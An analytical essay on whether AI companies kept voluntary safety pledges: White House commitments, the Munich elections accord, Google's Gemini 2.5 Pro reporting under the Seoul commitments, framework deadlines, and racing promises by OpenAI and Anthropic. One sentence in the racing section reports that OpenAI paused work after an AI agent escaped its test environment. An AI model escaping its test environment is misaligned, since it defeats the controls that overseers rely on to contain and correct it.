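Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The results section of the published paper gives the average as 22.9%, but that must be an error, because the average cannot exceed 20.8% if eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five got full marks.

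### What a zero means

A zero means that the search found no public document good enough to show that the company had done what the indicator describes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies never promised to publish such evidence, except under the sixth commitment, on public reporting. A company may have kept the other seven without telling anyone, so the study doesn't show that eleven AI companies broke their promise to protect their models.

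Companies can most easily excuse silence about security, since a detailed account of how they guard their model weights would also help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that at least one company had met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without harm. That seems right, since a company can confirm that it has an insider threat programme without explaining how to get round it. This is a reason to want more disclosure, but it doesn't settle whether the silent companies were careless about security or only discreet.

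Inflection scored zero on weights, but its own account suggests that the score may have been too low. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to signatories in December 2024 for its report *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It asked about both the White House commitments and the elections accord, and published the replies of Amazon (2025), Inflection and others. Inflection wrote that it encrypted its weights in storage and in transit, and that only authorised staff who had passed extra background checks could handle them. If this is true, it deserved at least one point and probably two. But its email arrived in January 2025, after the cut-off, and is only the company's word. The reply therefore doesn't prove that Inflection kept the promise, but it does make the zero weak evidence that Inflection broke it.

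In the same email, Inflection said that it had no formal watermarking system yet, but it had scored 100% on watermarking. The commitment concerns audio and images, and companies that made no audio or image models got the points by default. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks on it, many for this reason.

The scorers made no similar allowance for companies with few weights to protect. Palantir told the Brennan Center that developing foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products) was not a core part of its business, so it had few unreleased weights to safeguard. It scored zero for protecting weights and 100% for watermarking. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for asking the same things of companies with such different businesses, and recommend tailoring commitments to each company or to its place in the supply chain. Their own scoring might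 have handled these differences better with a "not applicable" category.

Some zeros may be mistakes. In the longer version, the scorers gave Amazon a zero for external red-teaming because they found "no relevant evidence", yet their notes on another indicator cite an Amazon report that describes it. They gave Apple a zero for reporting safety evaluations but noted that it did report some; perhaps they considered those too narrow. The researchers warn that their search was not exhaustive, since companies take documents down or bury them several pages deep, and that yes-or-no scores lose information. Readers can find these oddities because the researchers published their reasons.

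A point does not prove compliance either. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to reward constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against those steps. The promise of "protecting children" gave them little basis for judging compliance, and they wondered whether commitments this broad mean anything.

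Companies also published their own assessments, some of which conflict with the scores. Meta counted the release of documents about its models as sharing information. Wang and colleagues did not, because they wanted sharing that went beyond what was public. Meta's reading is at least arguable, since the commitment doesn't specify that the information must be private. Salesforce cited its scheme for rewarding people who find software bugs, but got no credit because it had not specified that the scheme covered its AI systems.

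In their replies to the Brennan Center, OpenAI and Google interpreted some commitments loosely. For the promise to help citizens understand AI, on which no company earned the point, OpenAI listed stories about how customers such as Moderna and the job site Indeed use its products. Google cited its signing of a newer set of promises, the 2024 Seoul commitments, as evidence that it had kept its earlier promise to share information.

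### The Munich accord on elections

Twenty technology companies announced the AI Elections Accord, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. The conference now counts 27 signatories. The accord was well drafted in some respects. It ran "through 2024" and defined the content it was meant to counter: convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake what candidates or officials say and do, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote.

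The eight steps the companies committed to are much looser. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* reported that the vagueness probably helped win over such a varied group. A few weeks later, the Brennan Center (2024) criticized the accord for having no reporting requirement or benchmarks, and called for monthly reports on specific matters. The table shows the wording of each step beside what the centre wanted to know.

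| Step | Wording in the accord | What the Brennan Center wanted reported |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | "working toward" attaching machine-readable labels, "as appropriate" | Staff and money devoted to watermarking and labelling |
| Assessing models | assessing models "to understand the risks" | Results of the assessments |
| Detection | "seeking to detect" deceptive content | Staff and money devoted to identifying AI material |
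| Response | "seeking to appropriately address" what they detect | How much AI content they removed, and under which policies |
| Cooperation | "sharing best practices and exploring pathways" to share tools | Nothing specific |
| Transparency | informing the public, "for instance, by publishing the policies" | New policies and the action taken under them |
| Outside experts | "continuing to engage" with civil society and academics | How they had engaged |
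| Public awareness | "supporting efforts to foster" awareness | Steps taken and money spent |

None of the eight steps comes with a measure of success. A company that did nothing to detect deceptive content would break the third step, but one that made a weak, unsuccessful attempt would still have been "seeking" to detect it, as the step requires. The centre's list would have helped, though it mostly measures effort. If a company removed more fakes in October than in September, its detection might have improved, or there might have been more fakes to find.

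A year after the signing, the Brennan Center reviewed how the signatories had done. The companies had been given three opportunities to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update on the accord's website that September, and the center's own request in December. It found that 85% of companies gave the senator some information, but fewer than half contributed to the website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the center. Across the three opportunities, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, ElevenLabs and LG AI Research responded every time.

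Some answers included many figures. OpenAI estimated that in the month before the US election ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of five leading politicians. TikTok reported that of the videos it removed in the third quarter of 2024 for breaking its integrity and authenticity rules, it had caught over 97% before anyone reported them. That figure excludes violating videos TikTok missed, and it isn't limited to AI or elections. Other answers had almost no content, such as X's assurance to Senator Warner that its safety teams "remain alert". Amazon and Inflection did not mention elections in their replies to the centre.

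The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) describes the review's methods. The centre rated each commitment as met, partly met, or "not met or no information provided", and marked some as not applicable, for example where a chip designer could not have written a content policy. It accepted the companies' claims without checking them. The third rating covers both companies that did nothing and companies that didn't report, and missing reports accounted for 65.5% of these ratings. Anthropic received this rating for public education because its letter to Senator Warner covered the other seven commitments but not that one.

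Google's ratings for public education show most clearly that the centre was measuring how much detail companies gave. In its website update, Google wrote in general terms that it supported media literacy, and the centre rated the commitment partly met. In its letter to Senator Warner, Google described election information panels and a €25 million investment, and the centre rated the same commitment met. The centre allowed for differences between documents in its overall table by taking each company's best rating.

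The centre also had to decide how much the accord required. It applied more scrutiny where the wording was firm, as in "by sharing best practices", and less where the accord only gave examples. It still generally required companies to have done most of the examples before it rated a commitment met. The accord lists public education campaigns, online tools and support for other organisations as alternatives joined by "or", so a company that put all its effort into one of them could keep its promise without getting the top rating.

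The election results can't show whether the companies kept their commitments either. The Brennan Center accepts that nobody has direct proof that AI fakes decided a major election in 2024. The companies' precautions may have helped, or the threat may have been smaller than people had feared.

### Ranking disclosure or finding violations

Both reviews show how much each company has told the public compared with the others. OpenAI published far more evidence about its White House commitments than Apple did, and no plausible change to the scoring would reverse their order. Customers, journalists and legislators can reasonably press low-scoring companies to explain themselves. But a low score doesn't establish that a company broke a commitment, and a high score may rest on unchecked claims or on promises that never applied. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed a company's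 behavior, since it may have been doing the same things before it signed.

Wang and colleagues suggested that companies publish a report six months after signing on what they had done about each commitment, and praised Anthropic for a web page that does roughly this. The Brennan Center wanted signatories to pay into a common fund for independent audits. An auditor could have visited Inflection and found out who had access to the weights, but would have had to decide what "protecting children" required before judging whether Meta was doing it.

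The sixth White House commitment is the exception, because in it the companies promised to publish reports, so outsiders can check for a missing report and treat it as evidence of a breach. The reports "should include" the results of adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. According to Wang and colleagues, Amazon described its adversarial testing of its Nova models but did not publish the results. Whether that broke the promise depends on the phrase about the industry frontier. If the phrase means the frontier of July 2023, the promise may well have covered Nova, which came out in December 2024, and Amazon may have broken it. If it means the frontier at the time of each release, the promise covered Nova only if Nova was more powerful than every other model released by then.

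## Did Google break its promise to report on the safety of Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a first safety report on it three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, of breaking promises it had made at an AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping them. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for a safety report, so publishing one after the release did not violate their wording. The critics had a stronger case when they complained that Google would not say whether any government had tested the model.

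### What the companies promised in Seoul

Google was one of the original sixteen signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The UK government published the text on 21 May. In covering the Gemini dispute, TIME magazine and Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025) both misdated the summit to February.

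The dispute concerns three of the document's eight numbered commitments. The table quotes those three from AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text.

| Commitment | What each company promised | Qualifiers and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess "the risks posed by their frontier models or systems" at every stage of a model's life. Among other times, it must do this "before deploying that model or system". | Assessment "before and during training" is only "as appropriate". Companies "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". |
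| VII | To "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above", meaning commitments I to VI. | A company may keep back what "would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information", if the harm would be "disproportionate to the societal benefit". It should still share such details with "trusted actors", including its home government, "as appropriate". |
| VIII | To "explain how, if at all, external actors" take part in "assessing the risks of their AI models and systems". The examples are governments, civil society, academics and the public. The same duty covers outsiders' part in judging the company's safety framework and whether the company follows it. | None, apart from "if at all". |

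Google's critics also relied on an unnumbered pledge near the top of the document, in which the companies affirm a list of best practices. The list repeats the eight White House promises almost item by item, including the promise to "publicly report" what models can do and how people should use them.

None of these clauses sets a deadline for publication. The text defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deploy". A company's home government is that of the country where it is headquartered, which for Google is the United States. Commitments I and VII therefore give the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, no special claim on Google. The text also leaves open what a company must share with "trusted actors" and when, a question to which Belfield (2025) devotes a paper, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during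 training”?*

### From the release to the open letter

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It published no safety report that day. Within days, according to TIME, Google had opened the model to Gemini's hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no report because the release was "experimental". She said Google uses such releases to collect feedback and improve a model, and publishes the model card at the production launch. Google had still not published a card by 9 April. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model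 is missing a key safety report*, wrote that Google did not answer when they asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". The card did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with results from its tests for dangerous capabilities, which reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The document mentioned outside testers but did not name them. Google published more technical reports by the end of June, but still did not name the testers or say whether they included governments.

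The campaign group PauseAI UK released its open letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), on 29 August. The letter's web page now lists 63 parliamentarians, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary. After the letter's release, Google told TIME what it had not told reporters in April, that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The institute, however, had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

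### The spirit of commitment I

The letter links to a background note, PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which makes two charges. The first is that Google went against "the spirit of commitment I", because its first safety report came out nearly a month after people could start using the model and did not mention external testing. The second is that Google "explicitly violated commitment VIII" by not stating whether governments took part in the testing, even after reporters asked.

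PauseAI was right not to allege that Google broke the literal wording of commitment I, which requires a company to assess risks. Google says it did so before releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nobody has produced evidence to the contrary, though such evidence would be hard for anyone outside Google to produce.

Commitment I is also a weak basis for a duty to publish, even in spirit. Its evident purpose is that a company should know a model's dangers before people start using it, which it can do without telling anyone. The complaint about lateness fits better under commitment VII or the pledge to "publicly report", which are about informing the public. Google can answer that neither has a deadline and that it did publish. But a safety report is much less useful once millions of people are already using the model, and readers had to wait 34 days for the results on dangerous capabilities. The delay therefore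 counts against the spirit of both clauses.

Google's August statement to TIME gives critics a better argument under commitment I than the one in PauseAI's note. If the UK institute received the model only after the release, its findings cannot have influenced the decision to release it. But under the commitment, companies only "should" consider outside evaluations, and only "as appropriate". Google also named three other testers, and TIME doesn't report when they did their work. If they tested the model before 25 March, Google probably satisfied even a strict reading. Otherwise, Google would have to argue that no outside evaluation was appropriate for a model it was advertising as its most capable yet, and I doubt many readers of the clause would accept that. An auditor could establish the dates quickly, but would still have to decide what "as appropriate" requires.

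Critics who mainly cared about early access for the British institute had a more suitable promise to cite. Companies at the Bletchley summit of November 2023, which Google DeepMind attended, had committed to work with the institute on testing models before deployment, according to a government statement on the UK Parliament website. However, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report that three of the four major developers that had agreed to such testing had not provided access by late April 2024.

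### The letter of commitment VIII

The charge under commitment VIII is stronger, mainly because the words "if at all" mean that even a company that used no outside testers must say so. A company would also struggle to plead confidentiality, because the exception for sensitive information is in commitment VII and covers what companies disclose about commitments I to VI, while commitment VIII has no exception of its own.

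Google did not mention outside testers for 34 days, and took five months to confirm that a government body was among them. Even then, a list of names does not adequately explain how the testers took part.

Google doesn't discuss the wording of commitment VIII in its published replies, but it could have argued from that wording in two ways. The commitment has no deadline, so an explanation in August could still count. It also refers to a company's "AI models and systems" in general, so a company might satisfy it with one standing description of how it works with outsiders, without a new statement for every release. PauseAI assumed that the commitment applies to each model and must be met at about the time of release.

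I think PauseAI's reading is more natural. People who want to know whether a government has tested a particular model learn little from a general statement that governments sometimes test models. On that reading, Google was in breach for much of the spring and summer of 2025. But readers have to infer both "each model" and "at release" from the text, so "explicitly violated" is too strong.

Google mainly replied that it was "fulfilling" its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It added that its models undergo rigorous checks "as part of our development process", including by the UK institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Most people would take this to mean that the institute had tested the model before the public could use it, but by Google's own account it had not. Google's claim about these checks is accurate only if development continued after 25 March, when hundreds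 of millions of people were about to get access.

### Is an experimental release a deployment?

The signatories of the open letter argued that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". Doshi's explanation implied that the relevant launch had not happened yet. The table shows what follows from each view.

| Charge against Google | If deployment happened on 25 March | If deployment happened at the production launch |
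|---|---|---|
| It did not assess the risks before deployment | False, if Google's account of its internal tests is true | False, on the same condition |
| The UK institute received the model too late | True, though "as appropriate" may excuse it | Unclear, since Google said only that it shared the model after 25 March |
| It had no safety report ready at deployment | True, but no clause required one by then | False, because the model card came before the final version |
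| It did not explain what part governments played | Depends on whether commitment VIII applies to each model | The same |

The meaning of "deployment" matters most for outside testing. It matters less than both sides assumed for the missing report, because the expectation that a report is due at deployment comes from industry custom and Google's own practice rather than the pledge's wording. A critic can argue that the custom is part of what everyone understood the pledge to mean. If so, Google's report was 22 days late on one reading of "deployment" and early on the other.

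The letter's interpretation of the word is better. People can misuse a model, or suffer from its faults, as soon as they have access to it, whatever the company calls the release. If deployment depended on the label, a company could put off every duty that applies before deployment by never declaring a model finished. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a car maker that asks the public for feedback on when the brakes fail.

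Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was fairly clearly a deployment, even though the word has no sharp boundary. Google's general approach has some merit, since trying a model on a small group first is a sensible precaution and could reasonably count as development, but this release was much larger than that.

Google's 2023 promise to the White House avoids the problem. As Nolan and Kahn describe it, Google pledged to publish reports for all major public releases of models more powerful than the current state of the art. The pledge applies to each release, and an experimental release that anyone can use is still public. It also hardly matters here which "frontier" the White House meant, though that uncertainty made Amazon's Nova models hard to judge. If Google's benchmark claims were true, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of both the models of July 2023 and its rivals of March 2025. Google therefore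 clearly owed a report, but the pledge doesn't specify how soon, and three weeks might be soon enough.

Other companies have also relied on how a model is classified. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", since its own o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. The Seoul text gives that argument some support, because it defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

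Google faced another such dispute in February 2026, this time under its own safety framework, which requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". An updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Google at first said its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied because Deep Think ran on that model. Google later said it had also run further tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

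### What the British government would say

Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), which reproduces the official record, includes two questions that MPs asked the British government before the open letter appeared. One was whether the technology secretary would hold discussions with Google about its compliance, and the other was what assessment he had made of that compliance in relation to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, gave the same answer to both, on 2 and 7 July 2025, and did not say whether Google had complied. She said the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute was in continuing discussions with the major developers. She also welcomed Google's latest framework and its plans to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

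The institute is part of Clark's department, so officials there could easily have found out whether and when Google had shared the model. The public learned this from a magazine about seven weeks later.

The government may have had a decent reason to stay quiet, since companies give the institute access voluntarily and might stop if it embarrassed them. In January 2026 an MP asked whether other companies had given the institute the same early access that Google DeepMind had provided for Gemini 3. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan replies that the government gives no "running commentary" on such matters because of commercial and security sensitivities. If the MP's premise was right, Google had at least shared its next major model before release.

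When the companies signed in May 2024, the same department had told Computer Weekly that the agreements "speak for themselves". The commitments don't make the British government their judge, but it had helped to arrange them and announced them publicly. If it would not interpret them, it is hard to think who else could have done so with any authority.

### The Paris deadline

In the same document, the companies did set a deadline for one promise. They said they would publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, a paper from January 2025, already gave those dates as the deadline, so critics did not invent it afterwards.

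Google met this deadline. Several other companies plainly did not. Comparing the original list of sixteen with the frameworks that METR had found by December 2025 leaves six companies without one, ten months late:

- IBM
- Inflection AI
- Mistral AI
- Samsung Electronics
- Technology Innovation Institute
- Zhipu AI

IBM and Samsung had published the partial documents described earlier, so their cases are debatable. The other four had published no framework.

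*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at eight out of twenty, including all three Chinese signatories. Two of those three, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined after the Seoul summit. The UK government added the later signatories to its list only on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began, so it seems harsh to blame the two companies for missing the original date, though they had still published nothing by the end of the year.

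Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in February 2025 that, according to Gallagher, consisted largely of placeholders, and followed it with a fuller version in August. Gallagher counts the framework as six months late. Although the draft could be said to meet the deadline, I would side with Gallagher, because the companies had promised to use their frameworks "to demonstrate how" they were developing AI responsibly, and a document made up largely of placeholders can't demonstrate much. Judging xAI therefore takes more argument than judging Mistral, which requires only a web search. xAI has since replaced the text again, with its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect from 30 June 2026.

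These failures were easy to establish because the companies had promised to publish their frameworks by a set date, which ruled out the excuses that Google could use. Once the summit was over, a company could not say that its framework was "forthcoming" or that it existed but was confidential. Critics could check the promise without leaked records, the company's cooperation or a ruling on what "deploy" means. The three demands in the open letter would have made reports on new models similarly easy to check. The signatories wanted Google to define deployment as public access, publish a timeline for its safety reports, and name the outside testers for each model and give the dates of their work.

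A deadline is less help in judging whether what a company has published is good enough. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories after the Paris summit and found that ten had not fulfilled every component of the commitment. Those ten included Meta, which had a framework, and Mistral, which had none. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN agency for digital technology, divides the Midas Project's results into six companies that met the commitments in full, four that met them in part and six that fell short. Another grader might well draw the line between full and partial compliance elsewhere.

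The Seoul text does set one standard for content. It requires thresholds for intolerable risk and adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Companies with thresholds like these may have met the Paris deadline and still fallen short of the Seoul text, but a critic would have to show this for each framework.

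## Can anyone show that a promise not to race or build weapons was broken?

Google's critics could compare the dates of a release and a report. Accusations of racing are harder to judge because a race needs at least two parties and few promises specify how fast is too fast. Promises not to build weapons are clearer, but most of the relevant work is done under confidential contracts.

### Two kinds of race

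Two of the Asilomar principles are about races. Principle 5, "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards," is about developers who skimp on safety to be first. Principle 18, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided," is about armies competing to acquire weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The Future of Life Institute published a discussion of each principle in 2017, and *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017) distinguishes the two kinds of race in a footnote.

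A company can cut corners on safety without selling anything to an army, and a weapons maker that tests every drone thoroughly can still contribute to an arms race. People often merge the two problems because governments describe commercial AI as a contest between nations. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that when AI companies' leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, replied that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

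Principle 18 doesn't assign a duty to anyone. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Conn that it seemed to have no "operational form". "It takes two people to race," he said. "So whose fault is it if there is a race?" He expected each side to deny that it was racing, improve its own weapons and ask the other side to relax. Each could describe its own programme as a response to the other's, and the principle provides no way to decide between the two accounts.

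Principle 5 does name a group, but it requires cooperation, which no team can achieve alone. It is hard to say that a laboratory broke the principle if it proposed a joint testing standard and its rivals ignored it. The principle also depends on safety standards, and in 2017 hardly any existed for advanced AI. Susan Craw, an AI professor quoted in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), thought it would be "quite difficult to police that", except by people accepting the principle.

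Principle 5 also does not forbid speed, so a critic cannot show a breach just by showing that a company is moving very fast. The critic must also identify a standard, show that the company fell short of it, and show that the company failed to cooperate. The company might be able to rebut the last point by belonging to an industry safety body such as the Frontier Model Forum.

Companies can also defend themselves by arguing that nobody can safely slow down alone. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to see their position as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would have preferred a joint slowdown. Each can then truthfully say that it would have slowed down if the other had.

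This defence has some force, but it explains less than it seems to. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out that the leading companies could in theory choose to slow down. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its test environment, and according to Constantin it described the pause as coming "at a real competitive cost". A company that has paused once can't claim that competition makes every pause impossible. Pressure to move fast also doesn't excuse a company for skipping a test that would have taken an afternoon.

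### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A promise that binds one named company avoids Weld's problem. The best-known example is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

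OpenAI plainly still competes with Anthropic and Google, so any charge of breach depends on whether the promise's trigger has been met. The table lists the parts of that trigger.

| Condition | What outsiders can observe | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is "value-aligned" | Its published values and legal structure | Whose values it should be aligned with |
| It is "safety-conscious" | Its safety framework, test reports and any pauses | How much caution is enough |
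| It is close to building AGI | Its products and test results | Whose forecast counts, and whether the two-year example applies |
| It gets there before OpenAI | How the companies' public models compare | How their unreleased models compare |
| The two sides agree on specifics | An agreement, if they announce one | How soon OpenAI must start negotiating, and what happens if talks fail |

The two-year example is hard to check, even though it contains numbers, because nobody can measure the chance that a company will build AGI. One forecaster might say 30% and another 70% after reading the same evidence. Waiting two years wouldn't settle who was right, since an event with a 60% chance fails to happen four times in ten. OpenAI also wrote only that this "might be" a typical trigger, so it could choose another.

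The clause also seems written for a race with a clear leader. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, several of them could have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within the same two years, and the clause has no provision for a near tie.

A blog post of March 2026 argued that OpenAI's Charter now required it to give up the race. It cited forecasts by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AGI was near, and a public ranking that placed rivals' models above OpenAI's. The argument about timing has since grown stronger, because by September, according to Axios, OpenAI's leaders were openly referring to the arrival of AGI. If AGI is that close and the other leading companies are only months behind, at least one of them probably has a better-than-even chance of building it within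 two years.

But that evidence can also support the view that OpenAI didn't break its promise. If OpenAI is the company reaching AGI, no rival has come close "before we do", and the condition fails. OpenAI can therefore escape the duty by reaching AGI first. The Charter even encourages it to try, by stating that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to affect how AGI turns out.

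Critics who think that every leading company is reckless have a different difficulty, because the Charter's clause only commits OpenAI to help a rival that is safety-conscious. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI "is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. If he is right about Anthropic, it is hardly the kind of project the clause describes, and OpenAI owes it no help.

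Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise not to race. An auditor with full access to the companies' records could compare their unreleased models, but would still have to decide which forecast to use and how much caution makes a project safety-conscious.

### What OpenAI has done with the clause

The most serious complaint about the clause concerns OpenAI's 2019 investment deal with Microsoft. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a New Yorker account in which Amodei, then at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with preserving the clause at the top, and Altman agreed. According to the account, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him. Amodei recalled, "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed."

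According to Tech Brew, Amodei's notes document his demand. The contract would be better evidence of the veto than anyone's memory. But even if the account is right, the veto didn't break the wording of the Charter, which doesn't mention mergers. OpenAI could still have stopped training new models and lent its staff to a rival. The veto did let an investor with good reason to object block a merger, the most obvious way to keep the promise, so it's fair to argue that it went against the spirit of the clause.

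In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and approached Anthropic about merging the two companies, but Amodei declined. The approach came during a leadership crisis, so it is poor evidence that the directors thought the Charter's trigger had been met.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later described the clause more loosely, as one about "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them". This omits the promise's conditions and narrows the help, because assisting a rival "to advance safety" could mean sharing research while OpenAI continued its other work. The software developer Simon Willison compared archived copies of the Charter itself and found the text unaltered since at least March 2019.

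The strongest evidence that the Charter still applies comes from a legal agreement, the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) when it restructured its business in October 2025. Under point 4, the new for-profit company, a public benefit corporation (PBC), "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes under the memorandum, and neither side can end it alone. OpenAI therefore can't quietly replace the Charter with the five principles that Altman announced in April 2026, or at least would have to explain why if it took the Charter off its website.

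In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, treats this as a renewed commitment to stop and assist. It quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions". But the coalition also notes that the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

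Under point 4, the California attorney general would have a simple case if OpenAI stopped publishing the Charter. But if OpenAI kept publishing it and ignored the clause about competing, the attorney general would have to argue that the words "will use" create a separate duty to follow it. A court might accept that, but it would then face all the uncertainties in the table. No member of the public could bring the case, because the memorandum applies only to the two parties.

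OpenAI accepted an outside judge of whether it had built AGI when money depended on the answer. Its revised contract with Microsoft, also from October 2025, provided for an independent expert panel to verify any such declaration by OpenAI. Willison thinks the contract's AGI clause has since ended. The Charter has never had a similar panel, which could have ruled on whether a rival was close to building AGI.

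The five new principles contain no promise to stop competing. In the nearest passage, Altman expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He doesn't say what would start such a period, and companies can collaborate while still competing. In 2018 OpenAI had promised to give way to a careful rival whatever anyone else did, but in November 2026 it argued that companies need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind.

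### Anthropic at the frontier

Anthropic has faced the most pointed accusations of racing, partly because its founders left OpenAI over disagreements that included safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning it.

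The following month Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, published nine complaints. Mowshowitz (2026) sets them out, along with Amodei's reply, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

| Calvin's complaints | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is designing its own chips, has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, lets Claude lead 26% of AI development tasks, and spends heavily on computing to speed up AI research | This is ordinary business and began before his call to slow down |
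| It dropped its unilateral promises to pause, and wrote a second, weaker safety framework | The company needs flexibility |
| It played down incidents in a letter to Congress, said "you can't do safety from second place", and circulated a bill that would override some state laws | Anthropic could have handled these better |

None of the nine is a charge that Anthropic broke a clause in force at the time. Calvin's complaint is mainly about inconsistency. He was asking what kind of company warns about a race while doing all this. A company can do both without breaking any promise.

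Amodei replied that much of the list follows from a strategy he calls the "race to the top", in which Anthropic tries to show that a company can build AI responsibly and still succeed, so that competitors have to match its safety practices. He wrote that these forces are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". He also gave his own list of things Anthropic had done for safety at commercial cost, including supporting California's SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, adopting strict safeguards against biological weapons, delaying its Mythos model, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He thought these far outweighed Calvin's list. Mowshowitz accepted that the costs were real but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic's decision in several cases.

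Some critics say Anthropic once promised not to advance the frontier, but there is little written evidence of this. In its core views on AI safety, published in March 2023, Anthropic said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it had held back the first version of Claude in 2022, and had begun to release Claude once the gap between it and the best public models was smaller.

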